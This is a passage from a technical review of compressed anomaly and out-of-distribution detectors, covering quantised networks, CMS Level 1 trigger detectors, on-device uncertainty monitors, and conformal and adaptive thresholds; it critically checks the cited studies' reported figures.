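QAT gave the flow a higher AUROC than PTQ, but the two versions also used different number formats. The distilled network has no PTQ version, so the comparison doesn't show whether distillation makes a detector more tolerant of rounding. The differences in detection rate are too small to rank the methods, given how few normal events lie above the threshold.

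Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. Vaselli and colleagues retrained an earlier variational autoencoder and got an AUROC of 0.60 for the leptoquark, although the model's developers had reported 0.92. Vaselli and colleagues suspect that the two groups divided and prepared the data differently. The gap is much larger than any change caused by 8-bit quantisation in these experiments.

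*Chopping and distilling variational autoencoders for real-time anomaly detection* (Cohen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation with "chopping" (removing the decoder and using a latent score). At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, chopping reduced detection of the four-lepton anomaly from 3.7% to 1.5%, while a small distilled network detected 2.4%.

The researchers also trained detectors on images of particle jets, with quark and gluon jets as the normal data. The smallest distilled network did much worse than its teacher on W bosons, slightly worse on Z bosons and better on top quarks, but these differences were not visible in the combined results.

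On the jet images, Cohen and colleagues distilled an autoencoder into a set of decision trees, which reach their output through a series of yes-or-no comparisons. The trees produced few distinct scores, yet their AUROC and curves were essentially the same as the teacher's, which seems to contradict the concern about ties. The researchers explain that detection depends on the order of the scores rather than their exact values. But tied events have no order, so ties are harmless only if they don't fall where the threshold needs to be. The jet tests used a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, so they don't show whether such a detector would work at the collider example's rate of 1 in 100,000.

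Cohen and colleagues measured all these rates in floating point and assumed that quantising the circuits would barely change them. The collapse of Abson and colleagues' mixed-precision network shows why developers should test this assumption on the quantised version.

### Compressed autoencoders for cameras

In *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024) tested a variational autoencoder on a small driving robot. Scenes with low and medium brightness counted as normal, and very bright scenes counted as anomalies. Before compression, the detector had an AUROC of 0.852. It caught 95.5% of the anomalies and raised false alarms on 25% of normal inputs.

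Quantisation to 8 bits reduced the model from 67 to about 18 MB. With quantisation-aware training (QAT), AUROC was higher than before compression, possibly, the researchers suggest, because quantised networks generalise better. Dynamic quantisation reconstructed the images more accurately than QAT but had a lower AUROC, so reconstruction quality was a poor predictor of detection performance. With pruning, too, the loss held steady until about 60% of the network was removed, but AUROC dropped sharply after about 50%. Overall, quantisation preserved detection better than pruning or distillation.

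This is encouraging evidence for QAT, but it covers only one kind of anomaly, and the researchers report no false-alarm rate for the QAT version. A threshold that gives a 25% false-alarm rate also lies in the bulk of the score distribution, where ties and clipping matter much less than in the far tail.

Their other detector was designed to detect unusual motion between video frames, with artificial rain and snow as the anomalies. Removing layers raised the KL score for both normal and anomalous frames, so AUROC stayed high. A device that kept its old threshold after this change could flag many normal frames. When about 90% of the weights were removed, all the scores dropped towards zero and AUROC fell sharply.

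Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, ran an earlier motion detector on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. They used it with Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for 8-bit integers. PTQ and the accelerator cut the time per detection from 149.4 to 58.3 milliseconds. More than half of the remaining time was spent calculating motion between frames, which the accelerator didn't speed up.

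Detection became slightly worse after compression. The network outputs its means and variances as 8-bit integers, which the device converts back to floating point to calculate the KL score. Feng and colleagues suspect that this conversion loses precision. The logarithm in the KL formula can magnify such errors. For example, with steps of 0.02, a variance of 0.029 rounds to 0.02, which changes its logarithm by 0.37.

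Another change made to fit the detector onto the device did more harm. The full detector examines six successive motion fields, but the embedded one examines only one. In floating-point tests with real driving videos, at thresholds that caught about 95% of rainy scenes, this change lowered the share of alarms that were genuine from 74% to 55%. For unusual motion in simulated videos, the share fell from 79% to 37%. Comparing the 8-bit detector with its own floating-point version does not measure this loss.

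### Quantised transformers and vision-language models

In *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*, Kuang and Wong (2026) tested the softmax score on small vision transformers, which are still very large for embedded devices. They applied PTQ at 8, 6 and 4 bits. The normal images came from ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, and the anomalies from six other collections, including textures, places, plants and animals.

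They measured detection with the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that are genuine across thresholds. The table gives the points lost between FP32 and 4 bits.

| Model | Trained on ImageNet-1k only | Pretrained on ImageNet-22k |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 9.5 | 15.0 |
| DeiT3 | 12.0 | 19.2 |

Both models lost more when they had first trained on ImageNet-22k, a much larger dataset. The most accurate FP32 model, the pretrained DeiT3, also lost 17 points of ordinary accuracy at 4 bits, but only 0.1 points at 8 bits.

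Kuang and Wong suggest that large-scale pretraining makes OOD detection less robust to coarse quantisation. Their evidence is limited to two pairs of models, and the models in each pair differ in more than pretraining. The pretrained ViT trained for longer, and the two DeiT3 models used different data augmentation. Kuang and Wong report no false-alarm rates at fixed thresholds, so their results don't show how a deployed alarm would behave.

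Bouguerra and colleagues found that 8-bit quantization did less damage to their vision-language models. They compared six scores, including softmax confidence, energy and three scores that use written class descriptions, on images from outside the listed classes. AUROC rose slightly for some combinations of model and method and fell for others. QAT preserved OOD detection even in a model, trained on noisy web data, that became less accurate and less well calibrated. Scores that used the class descriptions usually did best, though energy was close behind on standard tests.

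They also report a correlation of 0.994 between classification accuracy and OOD detection across 466,000 evaluations. A correlation over such a varied collection can still have exceptions, including the model trained on web data, so testing only accuracy may not be enough. The 8-bit averages cover only successful quantisations, and AUROC doesn't show whether detection fails at a strict threshold.

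### Known and unknown anomalies

Detection rates vary greatly even among anomalies chosen by researchers. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, Abson and colleagues' FP32 network detected 3.1% of the four-lepton events but at most 0.05% of each of the other three kinds. The collider studies all use the same four anomalies, so their agreement is weak evidence about other kinds.

Testing more four-lepton events would give a more precise detection rate for that decay, but it wouldn't show how often the detector catches unknown kinds of anomaly, because the four kinds tested are not a random sample of all possible anomalies. Any useful threshold leaves some inputs below it, and if a new kind of anomaly produces only such inputs, the detector will miss them all.

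Quantisation can create new blind spots of this kind by clipping values or, worse, wrapping them around. Abson and colleagues' input format covers values from −16 to just under 16 standard deviations. Their software clipped larger values, but an automatic conversion in the circuit could have wrapped +17 around to −15. They prevented this by converting the inputs before passing them to the software or the circuit.

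Testing a detector on the same anomalies used to choose it also makes the results look better. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs OOD samples at design time. Addepalli and colleagues trained ten copies of each detector and reported the one with the highest detection rate. Developers can reduce this bias by choosing compression settings using some kinds of anomaly and testing on others.

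Anomaly scores also depend on the normal data. Feng and colleagues tested two earlier detectors on driving videos from a different collection than the one used for training. In six of eight tests, AUROC was around or below 0.5, so the detectors did no better than chance, and normal scenes sometimes scored as more unusual than the anomalies.

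## On-device monitors and their statistical guarantees

An on-device monitor is a program that runs alongside a classifier and warns when an input looks unusual or the classifier's label is probably wrong. The device has no correct labels to check against, so the monitor relies on values computed inside the network. It must also fit in the memory the classifier leaves free.

### Why ensembles rarely fit

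A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several copies of a network, each trained from different random starting weights. The copies tend to disagree on unusual inputs, which lowers the averaged confidence. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times, switching off a random selection of units each time. An early-exit ensemble adds output layers partway through a network and averages their predictions with the final layer's.

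Ghanathe and Wilton (2024), in *QUTE*, tried to fit ensembles for CIFAR-10 on a microcontroller with 256 KB of storage and 64 KB of working memory. A deep ensemble of only two members exceeded the available memory by 1.9 KB, and an early-exit ensemble exceeded it by 270 KB. The early exits needed large extra layers, without which they were only 60% and 71% accurate, compared with 84% for the final exit.

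In *TCUQ*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025) measured program size and delay on the same type of chip. The table includes their own monitor, also called TCUQ.

| Version | Keywords, size | Keywords, delay | CIFAR-10, size | CIFAR-10, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 85 KB | 160 ms | 188 KB | 291 ms |
| TCUQ | 93 KB | 169 ms | 201 KB | 298 ms |
| Deep ensemble | 112 KB | 296 ms | does not fit | |
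| Early-exit ensemble | 158 KB | 352 ms | does not fit | |

Monte Carlo dropout needs little extra storage, but ten passes through the CIFAR-10 network would take 2.9 seconds per image.

### Early exits used only in training

QUTE, Ghanathe and Wilton's method, gets some of the benefit of early exits without storing them. It builds on the observation that shallow networks can be less overconfident in poor conditions. In fog, average confidence fell by 30% in a network with one stack of layers, but by 11% in a network with four.

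During training, the network has several early exits and the same number of small output blocks at its end. Before each batch, the software copies a layer of weights from each early exit into the matching output block, and the rest of the network adapts to those weights. After training, the developer deletes the early exits, and the device averages the predictions of the output blocks.

For CIFAR-10, QUTE adds about 8,200 parameters, compared with 397,000 for the early-exit ensemble. The QUTE network's confidence fell by 25% in fog and 20% under Gaussian noise. On a larger microcontroller that could hold all the methods, Ghanathe and Wilton found QUTE 31% faster than the early-exit ensemble and 47% faster than the deep ensemble.

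### SNAP-UQ

*SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) checks for unusual changes between one layer and the next. It attaches small prediction units, called heads, near the middle of the network and just before the output.

At each point, the device first compresses the previous layer's activations into a short list of numbers, usually between 32 and 128. From this list, the heads predict a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each channel of the next layer. The device then runs that layer as usual and compares the actual activations aᵢ with the prediction:

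e = (1/d) Σ ((aᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²

where d is the number of channels. Suppose a head predicts 2.0 for one channel, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An actual value of 2.4 contributes 0.64 to the sum, while a value of 3.5 contributes 9. If the heads model normal inputs well, e should average about 1 on them.

The heads learn from normal data without labels. Their training loss rewards accurate means and penalises large standard deviations, because a head could otherwise make every error look small by predicting a huge σᵢ.

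A weighted average of e over the two points gives the surprise score S. The device combines S with m, a measure of the classifier's lack of confidence, to get the final warning score:

U = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁S + β₂m)))

Developers fit the three constants on labelled examples that include corrupted or OOD inputs.

The heads store their weights as 8-bit integers and look up 1/σᵢ in a 256-entry table. At the default size, they add about 28 KB of parameters and typically increase the number of multiplications by less than 2%.

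The reported delays don't show how much time the monitor adds. On the smaller chip, Lamaakal and colleagues report that the keyword network takes 113 milliseconds with SNAP-UQ and 170 without it. Adding calculations can't make the same network faster, so the two programs must differ in other ways. According to the paper's breakdown, the layers they share take 81% of the unmonitored program's time, so removing everything else would save at most 19%, less than the reported 34%.

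### TCUQ

TCUQ checks whether the classifier's outputs are consistent over time. The device keeps a short history, 16 inputs for images and 20 for audio, and compares the current input with those one, two and four steps earlier. It calculates four quantities:

- how much the class probabilities have changed
- how much the features entering the last layer have changed
- how often the label differs from the earlier ones
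- how unsure the classifier is about the current input

A formula like SNAP-UQ's combines these into one score, with constants fitted on labelled normal and shifted data. With ten classes and 32 compressed features stored as bytes, the image history needs 16 × 42 = 672 bytes. In the table above, the whole monitor adds 8 to 13 KB of program size and 7 to 9 milliseconds. These delays are uncertain because the paper gives both 58.3 and 8.3 milliseconds for the unmonitored CIFAR-10 network on the larger chip.

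Consistency is a sensible signal for a camera pointed at one scene. If the label for a lorry switches between "lorry", "ship" and "car", something is probably wrong. But if the lens stays fogged, the classifier may give the same wrong label for hours. Four steps after the lens fogs, every comparison is between two foggy images, so only the confidence measure can still give a warning.

The tests also used collections of unrelated images. If CIFAR-10 pictures arrive in random order, the correct label changes about nine times in ten even when nothing is wrong. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well TCUQ would work on real video.

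### Results on corrupted and OOD inputs

The next table gives AUROC for two tasks. The "errors" columns show how well each score separates wrong labels from correct ones on normal and corrupted inputs. The "OOD" columns show how well it separates correctly classified normal inputs from out-of-distribution inputs, which are clothing pictures for the digit classifier, other sounds for the keyword classifier and house numbers for the CIFAR-10 classifier. G-ODIN is a specialised OOD detector that slightly alters each input before scoring it.

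| Method | Digits, errors | Digits, OOD | Keywords, errors | Keywords, OOD | CIFAR-10, errors | CIFAR-10, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Early-exit ensemble | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| G-ODIN | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| QUTE | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
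| TCUQ | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| SNAP-UQ | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

SNAP-UQ has the best or joint-best result in every column except the last, but many of the differences are tiny. The first four rows are identical in all three papers, which suggests that the later two reused the figures from *QUTE*. The networks may not be comparable. Lamaakal and colleagues give an ordinary accuracy of 99.0% for digits, while QUTE's unmodified digit network had an F1 score of only 0.91, and F1 is usually close to accuracy on this task. Another table in *SNAP-UQ* gives an OOD result for digits of 0.94 instead of 0.86, a larger gap than most of those between methods.

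The softmax AUROC of 0.07 means that the digit classifier was nearly always more confident about clothing than about digits. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.93, higher than any in that column, but a developer would need examples of the anomalies to know to reverse it.

SNAP-UQ's advantage is clearer for corruption than for OOD inputs. Lamaakal and colleagues compared it with a Mahalanobis score, which measures how far a layer's activations are from the average for the nearest class. SNAP-UQ detected drops in accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images after a median of 27 frames, while the Mahalanobis score took 36. But on OOD images of house numbers, the Mahalanobis score had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.95 against 0.94. An OOD input can have unusual features in every layer and still follow a normal pattern from one layer to the next, in which case SNAP-UQ's surprise score stays low.

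The three papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting drops in accuracy. An alarm counts as correct if accuracy over the last 100 inputs has fallen at least three standard deviations below normal. The table gives averages over types of corruption.

| Method | Corrupted digits | Corrupted keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Early-exit ensemble | 0.63 | 0.58 |
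| QUTE | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| TCUQ | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| SNAP-UQ | 0.66 | 0.65 |

On this measure, random alarms would score about the same as the share of frames that fall within a drop. That share could be high in the SNAP-UQ streams, where 5,400 of 7,400 frames are corrupted or OOD, so even the best methods may be only modestly better than chance.

False-alarm rates are more useful to someone deploying the monitor. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of the frames in accuracy drops, SNAP-UQ raised false alarms on 4.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 7.9% for softmax confidence. At one image per second, 4.2% is about 3,600 false alarms a day. Catching 95% of the house-number images produced far more false alarms, at a rate of 34.6% in one table and 44% in another, although both tables describe the same configuration.

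*SNAP-UQ* also reports error rates after the device rejects the most uncertain inputs, but these figures are inconsistent. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the error rate is 13.6% when the device accepts 80% of inputs and 9.8% when it accepts 95%. Out of 1,000 images, that would be 109 errors among 800 accepted images and 93 among 950. The 950 images include all of the 800, so they can't contain fewer errors. The actual acceptance rates may have differed greatly from the stated ones.

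### A conformal threshold

A developer can choose a threshold that comes with a proof about false alarms, using a method called conformal prediction. After finishing the monitor, the developer runs it on n normal inputs that played no part in training or tuning. With a permitted false-alarm rate a, the threshold is the calibration score of rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

counting from the smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The device raises an alarm only if a new score is strictly greater than the threshold.

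The proof assumes that the n calibration scores and the next normal score are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. If no two scores are equal, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 in the combined list. It exceeds the threshold only if its rank is above k, so

P(false alarm) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ a

For n = 999 and a = 1%, k is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score. A new normal score sets off an alarm only if it is among the ten highest of the 1,000 scores, which has a probability of exactly 1%. The proof does not depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the network.

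The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, and any one set may contain unusually low or high scores. With 999 independent calibration inputs, the long-run false-alarm rate of one device has a 95% chance of being between about 0.5% and 1.7%. A developer who wants to be 95% sure that this device's rate is at most 1% can set the threshold at the 995th smallest score instead.

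Very low false-alarm rates require large calibration sets. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, the set must contain at least 99,999 inputs, because with fewer the formula gives a rank larger than the number of inputs. A rate of 1% may be too high in practice, since a camera that checks one image per second would raise 864 false alarms a day.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for sensor data. Consecutive video frames from one sunny afternoon are nearly identical, and they are not exchangeable with frames from the following winter. Neighbouring TCUQ scores also share some inputs. Using only every fifth score would remove this overlap, but not the similarity between nearby frames.

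### Gradual drift and moving thresholds

Suppose scores on normal inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is set 2.33 above the mean to give a false-alarm rate of 1%. If an ageing sensor raises every score by 0.1 a month, the false-alarm rate reaches 3.4% after five months and 9.2% after ten. The original proof no longer applies, because later scores tend to be higher than the calibration scores.

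Downward drift in scores is harder to notice than upward drift. Suppose a type of anomaly initially scores an average of 4 standard deviations above the normal mean, with the same spread as normal inputs, so the device detects 95% of such anomalies. If every score falls by 1 standard deviation, the false-alarm rate drops to 0.04%, but the detection rate also drops, to 75%.

Recalibrating on recent inputs that someone has confirmed to be normal restores the bound, as long as later inputs are exchangeable with them. Most devices have no one to confirm this, so some methods adjust the threshold using unlabelled inputs. Lamaakal and colleagues give a simple rule for SNAP-UQ:

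τₜ₊₁ = τₜ + κ(Aₜ − b)

where τₜ is the threshold at step t, Aₜ is 1 if the device raised an alarm and 0 otherwise, b is the target alarm rate and κ is a small constant. Alarms raise the threshold, while quiet periods lower it.

Adding up the changes over T steps shows what this rule achieves:

average alarm rate − b = (τ_T₊₁ − τ₁) / (κT)

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every input triggers an alarm and raises the threshold when it is below 0, and no input triggers an alarm when it is above 1, so it falls. The threshold therefore never moves far outside that range, and the right-hand side shrinks as T grows. With κ = 0.01, the average alarm rate over 10,000 inputs is within about one percentage point of the target. This holds for any sequence of inputs, even one chosen by an attacker. Gibbs and Candès used a similar argument for adaptive conformal inference in 2021.

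However, the rule controls the rate of all alarms, including correct ones. If the lens fogs over permanently and every score rises, the device will raise many alarms at first. The threshold will then climb until the alarm rate returns to b, even though the classifier may still be getting most labels wrong. If the fog builds up slowly enough, the alarm rate may never rise noticeably.

TCUQ has the same problem. It estimates the level that 10% of past scores exceed and uses that as its threshold, without labels for which inputs were normal. If the estimate is accurate, TCUQ raises alarms on 10% of all inputs, so when half the inputs are anomalies, it can catch at most 20% of the anomalies. Lamaakal and colleagues call this step conformal calibration, but they don't prove a bound on false alarms. They test how closely the alarm rate matches its target.

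Pausing the updates whenever the monitor raises an alarm would stop the threshold from adapting to fog, but also to harmless changes such as new lighting, so false alarms might continue indefinitely. Without labels, the device can't reliably tell these cases apart, but it can record how far the threshold has moved since calibration and report a large change to an engineer.

### Low false-alarm rates without detection

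A bound on a monitor's false-alarm rate doesn't imply that the monitor detects any anomalies. A monitor that ignores its input and raises an alarm at random 1% of the time has a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it detects only 1% of anomalies.

For any monitor, the detection rate is limited by how much normal and anomalous inputs differ:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.2 and the false-alarm rate is 1%, no monitor can detect more than 21% of the anomalies.

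Images of horses hardly overlap with images of lorries, so this limit doesn't prevent a vehicle classifier's monitor from detecting horses. But the developer doesn't know in advance which anomalies will occur, and the monitor may accept every anomaly of a new kind.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether an algorithm trained only on normal data can come close to the best possible detector of a given type if it has enough examples. They proved that this is impossible in several settings, including one that allows anomalies to follow any distribution. They also found that it is possible under conditions that restrict the kinds of data or detector. Collecting more normal data is therefore not enough in general, and a claim about detection needs an assumption about the anomalies.

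SNAP-UQ set its alarm thresholds using streams of normal, corrupted and out-of-distribution inputs, then tested on different streams with the same composition. Its results therefore apply to the types of problem that were present when the thresholds were set.

### Thresholds for integer models

The conformal bound still holds after quantisation if the developer calculates the threshold from the scores of the deployed integer model. The proof depends only on the ranks of the scores, so it applies to any fixed scoring program, however coarse its arithmetic. The bound is not guaranteed for a threshold copied from the FP32 version, because quantisation can shift the scores.

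The safest way to collect the integer scores is to run the calibration inputs on the chip itself, because a simulation may round differently. At 169 milliseconds per input, 999 keyword recordings would take less than three minutes, and the 99,999 inputs needed for a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 4.7 hours. For the 999 recordings, the device only needs to store the ten largest scores seen so far, because the 990th smallest score is also the tenth largest.

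Integer scores often tie, so a monitor must raise an alarm only when a score is above the threshold. SNAP-UQ and TCUQ also warn when a score equals the threshold. If 21 of the 999 calibration scores tie at the threshold and nine are higher, their rule would flag about 3% of normal inputs. Under the strict rule, ties can lower the false-alarm rate but never raise it past the bound.

Quantising a monitor's scores can stop it from detecting anything, even while the bound on its false-alarm rate holds. If 2% of normal calibration inputs get 255, the highest 8-bit score, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is also 255. No score can exceed that threshold, so the monitor never raises an alarm and its false-alarm rate is zero.

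Lamaakal and colleagues found that SNAP-UQ performed almost as well with 8-bit heads as with 32-bit heads. Its precision-recall score for detecting accuracy drops fell from 0.71 to 0.70 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.66 to 0.65 on keywords, while the program shrank by 32 KB and 10 KB, respectively. In another comparison, AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution inputs did not change after they refitted the formula that converts surprise into a warning score. Neither measure shows how the monitor performs at a strict threshold.

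## Deployed detectors and hardware trials

Most of the tests described so far used inputs that researchers chose, but a detector in continuous operation has to handle whatever arrives, for months, while conditions change. Two anomaly detectors in the CMS experiment at CERN are among the best-documented examples. For intrusion detectors on microcontrollers, the evidence comes mainly from bench trials, in which researchers measure how fast a real chip processes stored data.

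### The CMS trigger

Bunches of protons cross inside CMS 40 million times a second, and a two-stage filter, the trigger, selects which crossings ("events") to keep. The first stage, Level 1, runs on FPGAs, takes 4 microseconds per decision and passes about 100,000 events a second (Gandrakota, 2024, *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment*). The second stage is a computer farm that reconstructs those events in more detail and stores about 1,000 a second.

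The Level 1 trigger therefore discards 399 of every 400 events. Vami (2026) points out in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that nobody can recover an event the trigger has rejected. Most of the trigger's rules look for something specific, such as an energetic muon, and an unexpected kind of particle could fail them all. The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) describes two neural networks, AXOL1TL and CICADA, that now run alongside 141 such rules and select events that look unusual for any reason.

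### AXOL1TL and CICADA

AXOL1TL works on objects that Level 1 has identified. Its 57 inputs are three numbers each for ten jets (sprays of particles), four electrons or photons, four muons and the event's missing transverse momentum. The network is the encoder of a variational autoencoder, with layers of 28, 15 and 8 units. Its anomaly score is the sum of the squares of the eight latent means. The developers used quantisation-aware training, with 6-bit weights and 8-bit inputs.

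CICADA works at an earlier stage, on readings from the calorimeter, the part of CMS that measures particles' energy. The trigger adds up 4,032 readings in groups of 16 to make an 18-by-14 image. Kennedy (2025) reports that a convolutional autoencoder scores such images well but, with about 300,000 parameters, was too large and slow for Level 1. The developers therefore distilled it into a network of about 4,000 parameters that predicts the autoencoder's score directly, and trained that network with 8-bit and 12-bit weights.

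The CMS Collaboration gives these figures for the two circuits on a Virtex-7 FPGA:

| | AXOL1TL | CICADA |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2,187 | 4,112 |
| Delay | 50 ns | 81.25 ns |
| Clock cycles | 2 at 40 MHz | 13 at 160 MHz |
| Lookup tables used | 4.3% | 19.6% |
| Multiplier blocks used | 0% | 21% |
| Memory blocks used | 0% | 12% |

Both delays are a small part of the 4 microseconds available. The CMS Collaboration concludes that a detector like AXOL1TL can be easier to integrate and monitor, while one like CICADA can cover a wider range of signals but needs more hardware.

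Pearkes (2025) lists three assumptions behind this kind of detector: anomalies are rare in the training data, they differ from normal events, and they are visible in the inputs. The third assumption depends on how much the trigger has already simplified the event. AXOL1TL receives no data on an eleventh jet, and CICADA can't distinguish patterns that differ only within a group of 16 readings.

### Events selected in 2024

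AXOL1TL began taking data in May 2024 and CICADA in October, according to Pearkes. Together they selected more than four billion events that year. The next table gives the CMS Collaboration's counts for three alarm thresholds. "Unique" events are those that no other Level 1 rule selected.

| Detector and threshold | Events | Unique events | Unique share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXOL1TL, medium | 4,216 million | 738 million | 17.5% |
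| AXOL1TL, tight | 2,617 million | 318 million | 12.2% |
| AXOL1TL, very tight | 948 million | 48 million | 5.0% |
| CICADA, medium | 12.5 million | 2.2 million | 17.3% |
| CICADA, tight | 6.5 million | 0.7 million | 10.2% |
| CICADA, very tight | 13.5 million | 3.5 million | 25.5% |

Nearly all the events came from AXOL1TL, because CICADA's medium threshold was active for only about 1% as many collisions. The 2024 record is good evidence that AXOL1TL can run for months, but it provides little evidence about CICADA over the same length of time. CICADA's very tight threshold was active for about 60% more collisions than its medium one. That can't fully explain the very tight threshold's higher count, because it also selected more events per collision than the tight threshold did, so its settings probably changed during that time.

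In the full-year counts, other rules also selected more than 80% of the events above AXOL1TL's medium threshold and 95% of those above its very tight one. That is much more overlap than Gandrakota's description of AXOL1TL's events as largely separate would suggest. The events with the highest scores tend to be crowded and energetic, and many ordinary rules select events with those properties. The events that only AXOL1TL selected mostly have less energy than those rules require, and the CMS Collaboration regards them as a new dataset that no earlier trigger could have collected.

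As a check, the collaboration looked at pairs of muons in AXOL1TL's events. Two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson, stood out clearly, and AXOL1TL favoured the rarer and heavier Z more strongly. The network had not been trained to identify either particle, so its score follows rarity to some extent. Most of the 738 million unique events are probably ordinary collisions in the tail of the score distribution rather than anomalies, and Vami says the next step is to search the events for new signatures.

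### Trials on a parallel system

CMS first ran AXOL1TL on a test crate, a copy of the hardware that makes the final Level 1 decision. The crate receives the same live data, but its output doesn't control what CMS records. Engineers could therefore measure how often AXOL1TL would have fired in real conditions without risking the loss of any data.

Developers also tuned the circuits to match the software bit for bit. As evidence, Gandrakota compares the distribution of scores from the trained network with that from an emulation of the circuit. Matching distributions are weaker evidence than matching scores for each event, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. The test crate also checks the physical hardware on collisions that no test designer selected, but it covers only those that happen during the trial.

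In deployment, AXOL1TL ran with five thresholds, each set for a different trigger rate. Gandrakota describes the 2024 setup, in which events above the nominal threshold went into a stream that keeps only minimal information, while those above the very tight threshold received full reconstruction. According to the CMS Collaboration, these rate-controlled thresholds made it practical to deploy the detectors in a working experiment.

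### Rates that depend on simultaneous collisions

Each crossing of the proton beams produces many collisions at once, known as pileup. A talk by White gives an average of 32 collisions per crossing in 2015–2018 and 50 to 60 in 2022–2026. Extra collisions add jets and energy, so ordinary events look more crowded and tend to get higher anomaly scores. The beams lose protons as they circulate for hours, so pileup falls and a fixed threshold selects fewer events.

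Kaur (2024), in *Anomaly Detection at CMS*, nevertheless found that rates stayed stable throughout each fill (one period of circulating beam) in 2023, and Gandrakota found similar stability in June 2024. There are two reasons for caution about these results. Quinnan (2024) describes AXOL1TL's rates as stable relative to other Level 1 triggers, whose rates also depend on pileup. If AXOL1TL's rate and the others all fell by 20%, their ratio would stay the same. The accelerator's operators can also hold pileup steady for part of a fill, which removes the main cause of drift during that time. They did this at 62 collisions per crossing for the 2023 training data.

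A network trained on data from one level of pileup may perform poorly at another. The CMS Collaboration says changes in pileup or in the detector's response can shift the scores, so the networks need continuous monitoring and periodic retraining.

AXOL1TL's fifth version replaced the fourth in 2025. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) reports that it adds a network for extracting features and uses a new score, the squared reconstruction error. At the same total rate, it detects a larger fraction of events than the fourth version for most of the simulated signals. The 2025 update also gave AXOL1TL a larger share of the trigger's capacity, according to *Real-Time Anomaly Detection in the CMS Level-1 Trigger with AXOL1TL* (2025). The new score needs new thresholds, and the counts from 2024 don't apply to the fifth version.

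### Automatic threshold control

Emami, Tosciri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC*, tested whether software could adjust thresholds during a run. They replayed 1.99 million randomly recorded events from public CMS data, taken during a 2016 run that lasted 16 hours and 28 minutes. They trained a small autoencoder on a different run as their anomaly detector and compared it with a standard rule that selects events with high total jet energy.

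With fixed thresholds, the rates of both triggers fell as pileup dropped. The autoencoder's rate drifted even though its inputs included the number of collision points in each event, which indicates pileup.

Their controller compares the measured rate with a target of 100,000 events a second and changes the threshold by

Δu = K_p · eₜ + K_d · (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

where eₜ is the measured rate minus the target, and K_p and K_d are constants. The first term corrects the present error and the second responds to its trend. Suppose K_p is 0.1 and K_d is 0.05 per thousand events a second. If the rate falls from 96,000 to 90,000, the error goes from −4 to −10 thousand, so the threshold changes by −1.0 − 0.3 = −1.3. The lower threshold lets more events through.

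The researchers tuned the constants on simulated data and used them unchanged on the real run. The controller held the rate near the target, and over the whole run it kept up to 25% more of the simulated signal events than fixed thresholds did. On simulated background, the gain was up to about 70%.

Part of this gain comes from recording more data, because the fixed trigger's rate fell below its allowance while the controller used its full allowance. An operator would probably get some of the same benefit by lowering the threshold by hand a few times during the run.

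The replay also limited the controller's precision. The controller updated after every 20,000 events, or roughly every ten minutes at the recorded sample's rate (the paper gives 12 minutes). At the target rate, only about 50 of those events pass, so chance alone moves the measured rate by about 14% from one batch to the next. A live trigger receives 20,000 events in half a millisecond and could measure its rate much more accurately, but Emami and colleagues have not yet shown how the controller behaves when connected to a working experiment.

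They then let one controller set both thresholds together by minimising a cost. In the simplest case, the cost was

C = |r − r_target| / σ_b + (1 − s) / σ_s

where r is the total rate, s is the share of simulated signal events that pass, and σ_b and σ_s set how much each deviation matters. In another case, they added computing costs and assumed that events from the anomaly detector take four times as much processing in the second stage. In simulation, the best settings then relied mostly on the jet-energy rule, with no significant loss of the two simulated signals.

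This result depends on the formula the controller minimizes, which has no term for unknown kinds of particle. A controller can therefore lose sensitivity to them without any penalty. To remedy this, Emami and colleagues tried reserving half of the total rate for events that only the anomaly detector selects.

### GELATO at ATLAS

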